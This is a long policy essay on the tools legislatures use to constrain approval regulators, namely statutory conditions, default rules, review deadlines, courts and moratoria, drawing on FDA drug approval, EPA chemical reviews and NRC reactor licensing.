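# How legislatures can constrain an executive regulator's approval decisions

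## What is an approval regulator, and how can a legislature influence it?

An approval regulator is a public body whose permission a firm or person needs before lawfully introducing a product or beginning an activity. Medicines agencies are the best-known example. Aviation authorities certify aircraft, nuclear regulators license reactors, and environmental agencies issue permits to build on wetlands. A licensing authority for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is still mostly a proposal. Legislatures create such bodies by statute and leave the individual decisions to them. If legislators suspect that a regulator is approving things faster than it can assess their dangers, they have roughly six tools. They can write conditions into the law, ban approvals for a time, cancel a decision, threaten to dismiss the executive, withhold money, or demand reports and hold inquiries.

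### Approval before use

Under approval regulation, a product cannot legally be sold until a regulator approves it. Section 505(a) of the American drug statute, quoted in the Pharmaceutical Industry Antitrust Handbook's chapter *Regulatory and Enforcement Framework*, forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application is in effect. Selling without approval is an offence even if the drug turns out to be harmless. Most products need no such permission, and the law acts after they cause harm. If a new chair collapses, for example, the buyer can sue and the state can perhaps impose a fine.

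*A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004) identifies two features of this kind of regulation. The regulator has discretion over who enters the market, and the applicant must prove its case with evidence. An ordinary trading licence usually lacks both, since anyone who pays the fee and fills in the forms gets one. Approval also differs from an audit, in which the regulator inspects a working business and covers most of the cost itself. Under approval regulation, the applicant pays for the experiments and must disclose the results.

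Approval requirements keep products off the market, including good ones. American law sorts medical devices into three classes, with the strictest controls on Class III. According to the Cato Institute's *Regulating Innovators*, moving devices from Class III to Class II led to a tenfold rise in entry by firms that had no approved devices, and the prices of procedures using the deregulated devices fell by 40 percent in one university hospital system's claims data. *Regulating Innovators* also argues that lighter regulation can improve safety by exposing firms to more lawsuits, although some rates of adverse events rose. This argument is strongest where a patient can trace an injury to a device and the maker can afford to pay, and much weaker where the harm is irreversible or exceeds any firm's assets.

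### One application, from filing to decision

In the United States, a firm developing a new medicine first tests it in clinical trials, which took more than six years on average, according to The American Interest's *Nudging the FDA* (2014). As results come in, the firm, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the sponsor, can file for approval, run another trial or drop the drug. To file, it submits a New Drug Application, typically thousands of pages of data and analysis. FDA staff review the application, which added more than a year on average at the time of that article, and the agency then decides whether to approve the drug.

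Other regulators break the decision into stages. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture, and how a nuclear developer needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. A staged process gives the regulator more than one chance to refuse and a legislature more than one point at which to attach a condition.

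Whatever stages the approval process has, the regulator works from a record that the applicant has built. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a product starts with an expected quality of θ/n, as if the firm had watched it succeed θ times in n trials. The firm knows θ, but the regulator knows only that it is either m or m − 1. Each further experiment is public and adds one to n, and also one to θ if it succeeds. The regulator wants to accept a product only if its expected quality reaches a standard k.

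Suppose that m = 3, n = 9 and the approval standard is k = 0.35, values that fit the model's conditions. One successful experiment raises the better product to 4/10, which meets the standard, and the worse one to 3/10, which does not, but the regulator sees the same single success in both cases. A second success would raise the worse product to 4/11, or about 0.36, so it would deserve approval too. The firm's private knowledge therefore matters most when there have been few experiments. Carpenter and Ting found that a regulator can set its probability of acceptance to deter firms from submitting the worst products, but that it "cannot screen out products that are just below standard".

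### Finding a risk and accepting it

The review involves two tasks that are easily confused. Risk assessment is the scientific work of finding how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Risk management is deciding what to do about the risk, including whether to accept it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the foundation of its food law, defines risk assessment and risk management separately. In risk assessment, assessors identify a hazard, characterise it, estimate people's exposure to it, and combine these into a statement of the risk. Risk management is a "process, distinct from risk assessment," in which officials weigh policy alternatives in consultation with interested parties. Article 6 requires officials to take the assessment into account, along with other legitimate factors, but not to follow it. If an assessment identifies a possible harm but leaves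 real uncertainty, Article 7 allows provisional protective measures until a fuller assessment is available.

In the United States, the distinction goes back to a study that Congress ordered, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Its lead recommendation was that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and choosing how to regulate them. The committee also wanted agencies to publish written assessments before making regulatory decisions, and to have outside scientists review those assessments. It proposed no radical reorganisation, because it thought the basic problem was missing data, which reorganisation would not supply.

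Risk assessment can be separated too much from risk management. D. Warner North, who sat on the 1983 committee that wrote the Red Book, reminded a later National Research Council workshop that the book had asked for a conceptual distinction, with communication in both directions, and that practice had arguably gone too far towards separation. Assessors who do not know what choice the managers face may spend years on a question that has no bearing on it.

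In *Science and Decisions* (2009), another committee of the National Research Council found that many risk assessments at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were taking 10 to 20 years, and that state and federal agencies went on making decisions without them. The EPA had been assessing trichloroethylene, a common groundwater contaminant linked to cancer, since the 1980s and had still not finished. It began assessing formaldehyde in 1997. Its air office had no updated cancer estimate for formaldehyde when it set an emissions standard for plywood plants, so it used an alternative one. The committee wrote that nobody knew whether decisions of this kind protected health. These decisions concerned pollution rules and clean-up, but an approval regulator whose assessments fall behind its decisions is in much the same position.

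The same committee warned against waiting for perfect science and said that timeliness matters as much as precision, and sometimes more. A legislature that only tells a regulator to finish its assessments first may therefore cause a standstill that lasts decades. The outcome then depends largely on the default rule, which determines what happens to an application if the regulator does not decide in time.

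Still, a legislature has good reasons to require that assessment come before approval and to leave individual cases to the regulator. Legislators cannot judge whether a trial shows liver damage, but they and the courts can check whether the assessment is dated before the approval. A rule about order also applies to every applicant, whereas a vote on each product would invite each sponsor to lobby for its own. And if the assessment is public before the decision, an official who accepts a high risk has to do so openly. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as a "complete" assessment. Here it means one that meets every condition the law sets before an approval may rest on it, and somebody has to write those conditions.

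### Why legislators delegate, and what they lose by it

Some have opposed delegating such decisions at all. According to the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, the Jeffersonians wanted Congress to write specific statutes because they believed that officials with wide latitude to interpret the law would end up making it. Their view became known as the nondelegation doctrine. Delegation still spread once the federal government began to regulate railroads in the late 1880s. Legislators have little time and mostly no training in toxicology or reactor physics, and a large agency can decide hundreds of cases in the time a chamber needs to debate one.

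Delegating approval decisions leaves legislators poorly informed about them. A sponsor knows more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator knows more about the application file than the committee that oversees it. By the time a legislator hears that an assessment was thin, the information has passed through the sponsor and the regulator, both of whom may prefer to call the assessment adequate.

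Legislators can monitor the agency and punish it afterwards with hearings, budget cuts or dismissals. They can also set procedures in advance that specify whom the agency must consult, which documents must exist before it decides, and what it must publish. The main advantage of procedures is that the legislature needs less knowledge to use them. Monitoring can be useful even when it is imperfect, because an agency that fears discovery has some reason to be candid, provided it believes the legislature would act on what it found.

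### What speeds approvals up and what slows them down

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled approval as a problem of when to stop looking. During a review the regulator observes harm building up according to

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the product's true danger, t is time, σ measures how noisy the evidence is, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. Dividing by t gives an estimate of μ with a standard error of σ/√t. Four times as much review therefore halves the error, and each extra month teaches the regulator less than the month before. In Carpenter's account the regulator also regards approval as irreversible, or reversible only at a cost to its reputation. So it does not approve as soon as the benefits seem to exceed the danger. It waits until they exceed the danger plus the value of what it might still learn.

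Outside pressure makes it harder for a regulator to wait. Producers and organised patients want early approval, and Carpenter gives people with AIDS as an example of a group that a regulator wishes to satisfy. Ministers may want the investment or the cure before an election. An agency funded partly by application fees has a reason to keep applicants content, and a government that sees a rival country moving faster on a strategic technology has a reason to press its own regulator. Mark and Scher note that governments may treat AI as such a technology. Other government agencies can also apply pressure. The 2009 committee of the National Research Council observed that some of the federal agencies seeking more say over EPA assessments were themselves potentially liable for clean-up costs.

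On the other side, the agency fears being blamed for a disaster. In the early 1960s the FDA declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, and Carpenter cites the view that this refusal helped the agency win wider powers in 1962. Patients who suffer because a good drug came late are harder to identify and seldom appear before a committee.

A shortage of staff and money also slows a regulator's work, but perhaps not the part the legislature wants slowed. If the regulator has a deadline for its decisions but none for its assessments, a shortage of assessors will delay the assessments while approvals stay on schedule, widening the gap between the two that worries the legislature.

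Fast approvals alone are poor evidence that industry has captured the agency. In Carpenter's model, firms that file many applications can expect quicker approvals even if their safety record is below average and the agency is neutral, because the agency knows them better and is less uncertain about what they submit. A legislator would learn more by asking what the regulator had established by the time it approved an application.

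### Three constitutional settings

A legislature's influence over a regulator depends on its control over the executive. Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* describes parliamentary government as a regime of delegation, in which voters choose legislators, legislators choose a prime minister and cabinet, and ministers direct departments. Parliament can remove the government by majority vote, but the majority usually belongs to the governing parties, which would have to vote themselves out of office over a decision such as a pesticide approval. Many regulators also operate at arm's length from ministers, so a change of government need not change who grants approvals.

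In the United States, voters elect the president and Congress separately. Congress can impeach a president for grave offences but cannot dismiss one over policy. A bill needs the president's signature or, after a veto, a two-thirds vote in each chamber. But members of Congress keep their seats even if they embarrass the administration, and their committees can be much more aggressive than those of a parliament with a loyal majority. Agencies also depend on Congress for their powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no American agency could run an approval scheme for AI models without a new law from Congress.

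The European Union has features of both. Its executive, the Commission, formally authorises many products after agencies such as the European Food Safety Authority have given scientific opinions. Parliament makes law jointly with the Council, where the member governments sit, but as a rule only the Commission can propose it. According to Del Monte's *The European Parliament's powers*, Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by passing a motion of censure, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. Parliament cannot censure a single commissioner, but it can ask the Commission's president to remove one, and the president must then either do so or explain the refusal. Censuring the Commission over one approval would therefore remove every commissioner, including those who had nothing to do with it.

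The table sets out the six tools across these settings.

| Tool | Who must agree to use it | Before or after approval | Does it reach a single decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with conditions for approval | Parliamentary system: a majority in parliament. US: both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber. EU: Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Before | Rarely; it covers all applications of a kind |
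| Moratorium (a ban on approvals for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met) | As for a statute | Before | Only if the ban names one product |
| Legislative veto (cancelling an executive decision without a new law) | One or both chambers, as the original law provides. In the US since 1983, cancellation takes a new law, so both chambers and the president | After the decision, often before it takes effect | Yes |
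| Dismissal of the executive | Parliamentary system: a majority in parliament. US: not available over policy. EU: two-thirds of votes cast and a majority of all members | After, though the threat can work before | No; the approval stays in force |
| Control of money | Parliamentary system: a majority in parliament. US: both chambers and the president. EU: Parliament and Council for the budget | Mostly before | Yes, if the spending clause names the product |
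| Reports and inquiries | Duty to report: as for a statute. Inquiry: usually one chamber or a committee | Either | It can examine one decision but cannot cancel it |

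## Can a law forbid approval until the risk assessment is complete?

Many laws already do this. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug in the United States, and since 2016, manufacturers have needed the EPA's decision on a new chemical's risks before making it. How well such a law works depends largely on what happens if the regulator doesn't make a decision. If products are then allowed by default, an understaffed regulator lets through products that nobody has assessed. If they are prohibited by default, understaffing keeps products off the market, and their makers start asking the legislature for deadlines.

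### How silence stopped counting as consent

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer filed an application showing that its drug was safe. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the FDA objected, so the drug could go on sale if the reviewer did nothing. The agency could extend the period to 180 days, but to block a drug permanently it had to find grounds for refusal and offer the company a hearing.

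Thalidomide came up for review under this rule. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative in September 1960, and the file went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the agency the month before. She thought the evidence of safety was thin and wrote back that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did the same each time Merrell sent more data, until doctors in Germany connected the drug with birth defects in late 1961. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Kelsey never had an assessment showing that thalidomide caused birth defects, only the power to call an application incomplete. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug onto the market by not responding within the 60 days.

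The Drug Amendments of October 1962 changed the default. The FDA must now affirmatively approve a new drug before it can be sold, and the company must supply evidence that the drug is safe and "substantial evidence", drawn from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that it works. The FDA still has 180 days by statute to approve the drug or offer the applicant a hearing, but the drug no longer goes on sale automatically if the agency misses that deadline.

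American drug law still treats the FDA's silence as permission at an earlier stage, when a company wants to start testing a new drug on people. The company may begin 30 days after it submits its plans to the agency, unless the agency orders a hold. A missed review does less damage at this stage than it would for a drug on general sale, because a trial exposes relatively few people, doctors watch them closely, and the agency can stop the trial at any time.

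Congress imposed a similar requirement for new chemicals more than half a century after it did so for drugs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the change in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a firm could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted against it. The EPA says it made formal determinations on only about 20 percent of submissions under that rule. In 2016 Congress amended the law so that a firm may start only after the EPA has made a determination on the chemical's risk and taken any action that determination requires.

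### More reviews without more reviewers

The EPA has mostly missed the statutory 90-day deadline. GAO found that typically fewer than 10 percent of the reviews the agency completed from 2017 to 2022 met it. Depending on the year, between 53 and 90 percent took 181 days or more. In May 2022 the agency was still working on a tenth of the notices it had received in 2018. GAO repeated the 10 percent figure in a January 2025 report on the same programme.

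By the EPA's count, hardly any of these reviews were late. Its regulations allow a firm to voluntarily suspend the 90-day review period, and the agency obtained a suspension in almost every case. When it searched six years of records for decisions that had overrun without one, it found 22, which it attributed mostly to data-entry errors. Congress had also allowed the EPA to extend a review by up to 90 days, but the agency must publish its reasons, and a firm can challenge the extension in court. The EPA told GAO that it had used this extension once, during the government shutdown of 2019. Suspensions attract less attention, and are perhaps less voluntary than the name suggests, since a firm that insists on its 90 days may get a hurried and restrictive decision.

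EPA officials blame the delays mainly on a lack of staff. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors and hoped to have about 11. The office that runs the whole chemicals programme had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees and thought it needed 374. Its appropriations had stayed roughly level for six years after Congress enlarged its duties. Applicants also cause some of the delay. If a firm sends information late, assessors have to redo parts of the assessment, sometimes more than once, which can add months.

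Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so slow reviews can prolong people's exposure to the older substances. This is a serious objection to refusal by default. But the review is supposed to find out whether a particular new chemical is safer, and the objection does not apply to a chemical that replaces no older one. An environmental group replied that Congress wanted thorough evaluation before sale and that nobody should judge the programme by its speed.

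A simple example shows the choice. Suppose that firms file 100 applications a year and the regulator has staff for 60 full reviews.

| What the law provides | Products released unreviewed each year | Files waiting after five years | Staff time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence means approval | 40 | 0 | A full review for 60, none for 40 |
| Silence means refusal | 0 | 200 | A full review |
| The regulator must review and decide every file by a deadline | 0 | 0 | 60 percent of a full review |

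If one product in ten is dangerous and only a full review can identify the dangerous ones, approval by default puts about four dangerous products on the market every year. Refusal by default lets none onto the market, but after five years it is also holding back about 180 harmless products. A firm that applies then will wait more than three years before its review begins.

The deadline makes every review worse. In Carpenter's model of approval, the error in the regulator's estimate of danger shrinks with the square root of the time spent on review. If staff time counts in the same way, giving each review 60 percent of the time would make the error about 29 percent larger (1/√0.6 ≈ 1.29) for all 100 products, including the 60 the regulator could have reviewed properly.

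Sorting applications by complexity can relieve some of this pressure. If half the applications are simple and need only a quarter of a full review each, the year's work falls to 62.5 full reviews, which the staff can almost manage. The EPA has tried something similar with new biofuels, combining six separate risk assessments into one report. But every applicant would like its product to count as simple, so the legislature has to consider who does the sorting.

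### Proposals to loosen the chemicals rule

The complaint about delay has led to draft legislation in Congress. In October 2025 Gary Palmer, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on the environment, said he expected a coming bill to ensure approval of new chemicals within TSCA's timeline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Ready Plan for Changes to Commercial Chemicals Law* (2025). House Republicans released a draft in January 2026. Borst (2026) reported in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* that the draft would make it harder for the EPA to ask for more time.

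The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee released a narrower draft in February 2026 that concentrates on new chemicals. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reports that it would extend the EPA's power to collect fees from manufacturers by 20 years. In its summary, the committee promised to define the key terms that govern risk evaluation. Both chambers had held hearings by early March. In a hearing statement that the law firm Bergeson & Campbell posted online, a committee member said that one of the drafts "would not scrap the safety protections enacted in the 2016 amendments".

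That may be true of the default rule, but Congress could keep the ban on making a chemical before the EPA has decided and still take away the extra time the agency now gets through suspensions. Without more assessors, the agency would then move from the second row of the table to the third.

Complaints from inside the EPA suggest that the pressure already exists. Staff alleged that the agency was putting the 90-day limit ahead of possible safety risks, and its inspector general investigated. These were only allegations, but the inspector general did report inconsistent reviews and too few resources for the process to work as intended, according to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*.

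### Do review deadlines make approvals less safe?

The best evidence on deadlines comes from drug approvals. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay fees that the agency uses to hire more reviewers, and in return it aims to act on nine in ten applications by a set date. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, later cut to 10. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

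*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its review deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Both estimates had very wide margins of error; the 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

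In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug still awaiting approval. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak moved with it, though the drop after the tenth month was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that officials were working to the deadline.

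They then followed 337 drugs after approval. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had more safety alerts. The study's standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. If, for example, 3 percent of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the central estimate would imply withdrawal of about 18 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline, but the data would also fit anything from 4 to 50 percent.

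Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when FDA staff settle the warnings on the label and consult outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. In a 2003 survey, FDA staff also worried about a rush to finish labels. But nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random. A reviewer with doubts about a drug may use all the time available, so approvals of troublesome drugs could cluster just before the deadline even if the deadline does no harm. The researchers tried to account for this by matching drugs on characteristics such as priority status and the disease treated, but acknowledged that matching cannot remove differences the data do not record.

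Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and several colleagues challenged the 2008 study soon after it appeared. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a later reply to the 2012 study, he, Schick and Lanthier argued that the dataset contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding those variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Agency economists have an interest in defending the agency's approvals, but they also know its records well. Withdrawals are rare enough that moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result. Harm to patients is therefore plausible but unproven, though the bunching of approvals is well established.

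Even if the harm is real, the deadlines may have done more good than damage by bringing useful drugs to patients sooner, a possibility Carpenter and colleagues left open. The FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug just before the date, which often returns the work to the company and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation than a bad approval. Since 2012, the FDA has counted its six or ten months for most new types of drug from the end of a 60-day filing period, which gives reviewers about two more months. A legislature that wants speed without a rush at the end could do the same, or require the advisory meeting and the draft label well before the final date.

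According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, Congress can set a time frame with no legal force, a hard deadline, or a deadline that carries a penalty for the agency. People affected by a delay can sue, but a court will order the agency to act only if the law requires the action. Such an order normally makes the agency decide, but the agency can still refuse approval.

### Eighteen months for a reactor

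*Executive Order 14300* (2025), which President Trump issued in May, directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to write rules requiring it to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months. The limit for applications to keep an existing reactor running is one year. These deadlines may be paused only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order puts fixed caps on those fees, so a review that runs over costs the agency money.

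The design resembles the drug deadlines, with a fixed date and a financial penalty, but it is stricter. The FDA's target allowed one application in ten to run late, while the order sets a maximum review time for every reactor. The order also reduces the NRC's committee of outside reactor experts to the minimum the law allows and directs it to concentrate on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. If Carpenter and colleagues are right about how rushed drug reviews go wrong, it is unwise to reduce expert advice while shortening the schedule.

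The order's defenders reasonably argue that a regulator that bills by the hour has little financial reason to finish. According to the order, the NRC has throttled nuclear power in this way. A cap on fees removes that reason for delay, but also removes the money for a difficult review. Studying later accidents will not settle the matter for a long time, because the NRC licenses too few reactors, and serious accidents are too rare, for a comparison like the one with drugs.

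Under the order, an applicant still needs a licence, the NRC can still refuse one, and a missed deadline does not count as approval. But the order directs the NRC to change its assessments as well as its timetable. The NRC must reconsider its assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small, and must limit its safety assessments where feasible to "credible, realistic risks". A regulator can meet a shorter deadline more easily if the law requires it to assess less.

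The NRC has fallen behind the order's schedule for rewriting its rules. The order set deadlines of nine months for proposed rules, in February 2026, and 18 months for final rules, on 23 November 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reported in May that the commission had issued five final rules and seven proposed ones out of 27. The commission had also renewed the Robinson nuclear plant's licence in under 12 months, so it can meet the one-year limit for at least some existing reactors.

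### When courts stop the licences

A judge may ultimately have to decide whether a regulator must finish its assessment before approving a project. In the United States, the main test of such a requirement has been the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires a detailed environmental statement before a federal agency takes a major action that significantly affects the environment. NEPA does not forbid harmful projects. An agency may license a reactor that it concludes will damage a river, provided that it has studied the damage first.

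The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, tried to satisfy the National Environmental Policy Act with little effort. Its staff would prepare an environmental statement and put it in the file, but the board deciding on the licence did not have to consider it unless somebody raised an environmental objection. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued. Congress had required the statement to accompany a proposal through the agency's review, and in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington held that putting it in the file was not enough. The commission had to weigh environmental costs itself, even if nobody objected, and could not postpone doing so for plants already under construction.

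The commission chose not to appeal and rewrote its rules, which delayed licences for plants that were nearly ready to run. The delay threatened the supply of electricity, so in 1972 Congress relaxed the condition that it had written and the court had enforced. It allowed the commission, for a limited period, to issue temporary operating licences before the environmental review had finished.

*New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) shows that a gap in one assessment can affect many reactors. For long-term storage of spent fuel, the NRC relied on a general finding rather than a separate study of each reactor. It had found that a permanent repository would be available when necessary and that plants could safely store the fuel on site for 60 years after their licences ended. The same appeals court threw out this finding in June, because the NRC had not examined what would happen if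 the country never built a repository. The NRC had also looked mainly at past leaks when it studied leaks from storage pools, and it had considered how likely a pool fire was without properly considering the consequences.

Dozens of licensing decisions depended on that finding. In August 2012 the commission announced that it would issue no final licences that relied on the finding until it had dealt with the court's objections, though staff continued to review applications. The suspension lasted about two years, until the commission adopted a new environmental study and rule in August 2014. The courts upheld the rule in 2016. The completed assessment left the commission free to license much as before.

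The suspension had little effect on plants that were already running. If an owner applies for renewal early enough, its old licence stays in force until the NRC decides. The original licence for Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City, reached its end date in September 2013, during the suspension, and the reactor kept running. Without a decision, a new reactor could not get a licence, but an old one could keep operating. A legislature worried about a product already in use should look at the renewal rule first.

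In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to intervene much less, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had approved it after preparing an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court found the statement inadequate because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges owe agencies substantial deference on how much detail a statement should contain.

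The ruling also affects the remedy. Under the court's reasoning, a flaw in the environmental statement does not necessarily undo the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better study. Opponents will find this hard to show. The NRC went back to issuing licences after filling the gaps the court found in 2012, so its lawyers could now argue that the gaps made no difference to its decisions. An agency that completely failed to study a question would probably still lose in court. But if it has produced a long statement with one weak chapter, its approval is now much less likely to be overturned.

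### What "complete" has to mean

*Seven County* interpreted NEPA, which leaves most of the content of an assessment to the agency. A legislature can write a law that leaves the agency less discretion. But if the law forbids approval until the assessment is "complete" without defining the word, the regulator it was meant to slow down will decide what "complete" means.

The EPA's first ten evaluations of existing chemicals under the 2016 law show how much a risk assessment's conclusions depend on its scope. According to GAO, the agency left some exposures through air, water and waste out of several evaluations because other laws covered them, and it generally assumed that workers always had protective equipment and used it properly. The evaluations were still complete in the sense that the agency had finished and published them. In 2021 the EPA announced that it would drop the assumption about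 protective equipment, which changed some of its conclusions about unreasonable risk for eight of the ten chemicals. Industry representatives thought the new approach ignored protections under other laws. The dispute over scope is therefore partly about policy, and legislators are better placed than assessors to settle it.

When Congress specified what a risk evaluation must cover, a court could enforce that requirement. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires an evaluation to cover a chemical's "conditions of use," including any use the agency can reasonably foresee. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the EPA had wrongly excluded old products still in use, such as asbestos already in buildings. The agency then had to plan a second asbestos evaluation to cover them. The judges could decide the case by comparing the EPA's rule with the statute, without assessing how dangerous asbestos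 insulation was.

An enforceable clause might read: "The agency shall not approve an application until it has published an assessment that covers every intended and reasonably foreseeable use, reports the result of each test listed in the schedule, and carries the signature of the chief scientist. An approval issued before that date has no effect." A court could check most of this against the file. The clause's last sentence addresses the problem of remedy after *Seven County*, because a judge would not have to guess whether a better assessment would have changed the decision. The law should also specify who may sue, since applicants have a strong reason to challenge a refusal, but often nobody has a comparable stake in challenging an approval.

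A law that lists the required tests can become outdated. After ten years, it may require useless experiments while missing the danger that matters. The 1962 drug law avoided this by requiring "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and letting the FDA decide what that meant for each disease. The wording has survived decades of changes in trial design, but it gives the agency more room to accept a weak study.

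Some evidence will not exist when the regulator has to decide, however carefully the legislature drafts the law. TSCA handles this sensibly. The EPA may determine that it has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, but it must then restrict the chemical by order until the firm supplies what is missing. This lets the agency finish its review without claiming to know that the chemical is safe. The approach would work badly for a product that is hard to restrict after release, so the better default there is to delay approval until the information is available.

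The law must also specify when the review clock starts and who can stop it. Kelsey could restart it by declaring an application incomplete, the EPA can stop it with the applicant's consent, and under the 2025 order the NRC may stop it only for the applicant's failure. A legislature that wants both speed and a full assessment could set one deadline for the assessment and a separate, shorter one for the final decision, which would start only after the regulator publishes the assessment. The regulator should have to publish a reason for any pause, so that legislators can see whether missing data or a staff shortage is causing the delay.

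Governments will sometimes want an exception, such as for a medicine in an epidemic or a power plant during a shortage. If the statute doesn't include one, the legislature may have to pass it in a hurry. Congress did this for reactors in 1972, and in 2022 when it lifted a certification deadline for two versions of the Boeing 737 MAX. It is safer to write the exception in advance, naming the official who may grant it and the date the temporary approval ends if the assessment is still unfinished.

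## Can a legislature ban approvals until a stated safety question is answered?

When every product of a kind poses the same danger, a legislature can deal with the question once, through a conditional moratorium that bans approvals for the whole class until a named body makes a specified finding. Every nuclear reactor leaves radioactive waste, for example, so a country with nowhere to put it has the same problem whichever design its regulator licenses. California, Sweden and the United Kingdom have each put such a condition in a statute. California's ban has lasted 50 years. Sweden's lasted about three, during which a government fell, and the British Parliament voted to lift its ban in 2015. The NRC's two-year suspension of final licences worked in much the same way, though a court brought it about, and Norway's pause on seabed mining came out of a budget deal.

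### California's condition on nuclear waste

Section 25524.2 of California's Public Resources Code bars the state's energy commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until the commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. Disposal has to be permanent, which rules out the pools and casks where American reactors keep their used fuel, but a repository need not be open when the commission makes its finding. The section exempts four reactors, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. A companion section sets a similar condition about reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used fuel to recover uranium and plutonium. The legislature passed section 25524.2 in a package of bills meant as a milder alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have severely limited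 nuclear power. Voters rejected the measure in June 1976, after the bills had passed.

The legislature kept the power to review the commission's answer. After making its finding, the commission must report it and wait 100 legislative days. During that time, either chamber can reject the finding by a majority of its members, giving its reasons and, where possible, guidance on how to correct it. The commission must then reconsider. If it reaches the same conclusion, another 100 legislative days begin, and only a statute can stop the finding from taking effect. One chamber can therefore delay the end of the moratorium, but extending it further requires both chambers and normally the governor. Nobody has used this procedure, because the commission has never made the finding.

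Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that federal law controlled nuclear safety and left the states no room to act. The Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new reactors in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the ruling surprised many observers. The justices agreed with the utilities that only the federal government may regulate radiation hazards, and they expressly rejected California's argument that a state may prohibit new reactors until the federal government has satisfied the state's safety concerns. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and could afford it, and the Court accepted California's claim that its law had an economic purpose. Without permanent waste disposal, storage pools would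 fill up, reactors might have to shut down, and nobody could predict the cost of their electricity. A committee of the state assembly had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related".

The distinction between cost and safety is thin, since nuclear waste is expensive largely because it is dangerous. The Court declined to investigate California's motive, and two of the nine justices would have let a state ban new reactors for safety reasons too. Still, a state or provincial legislature that wants a moratorium has to tie it to a question within its own powers, even if another question worries it more.

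The utilities also objected that California already had a commission able to judge the economics of each plant. The Court replied that uncertainty about waste did not vary between plants, so the legislature could settle the matter for all of them. This is probably the best general argument for choosing a moratorium over case-by-case review, but it works only if the question is common to every application.

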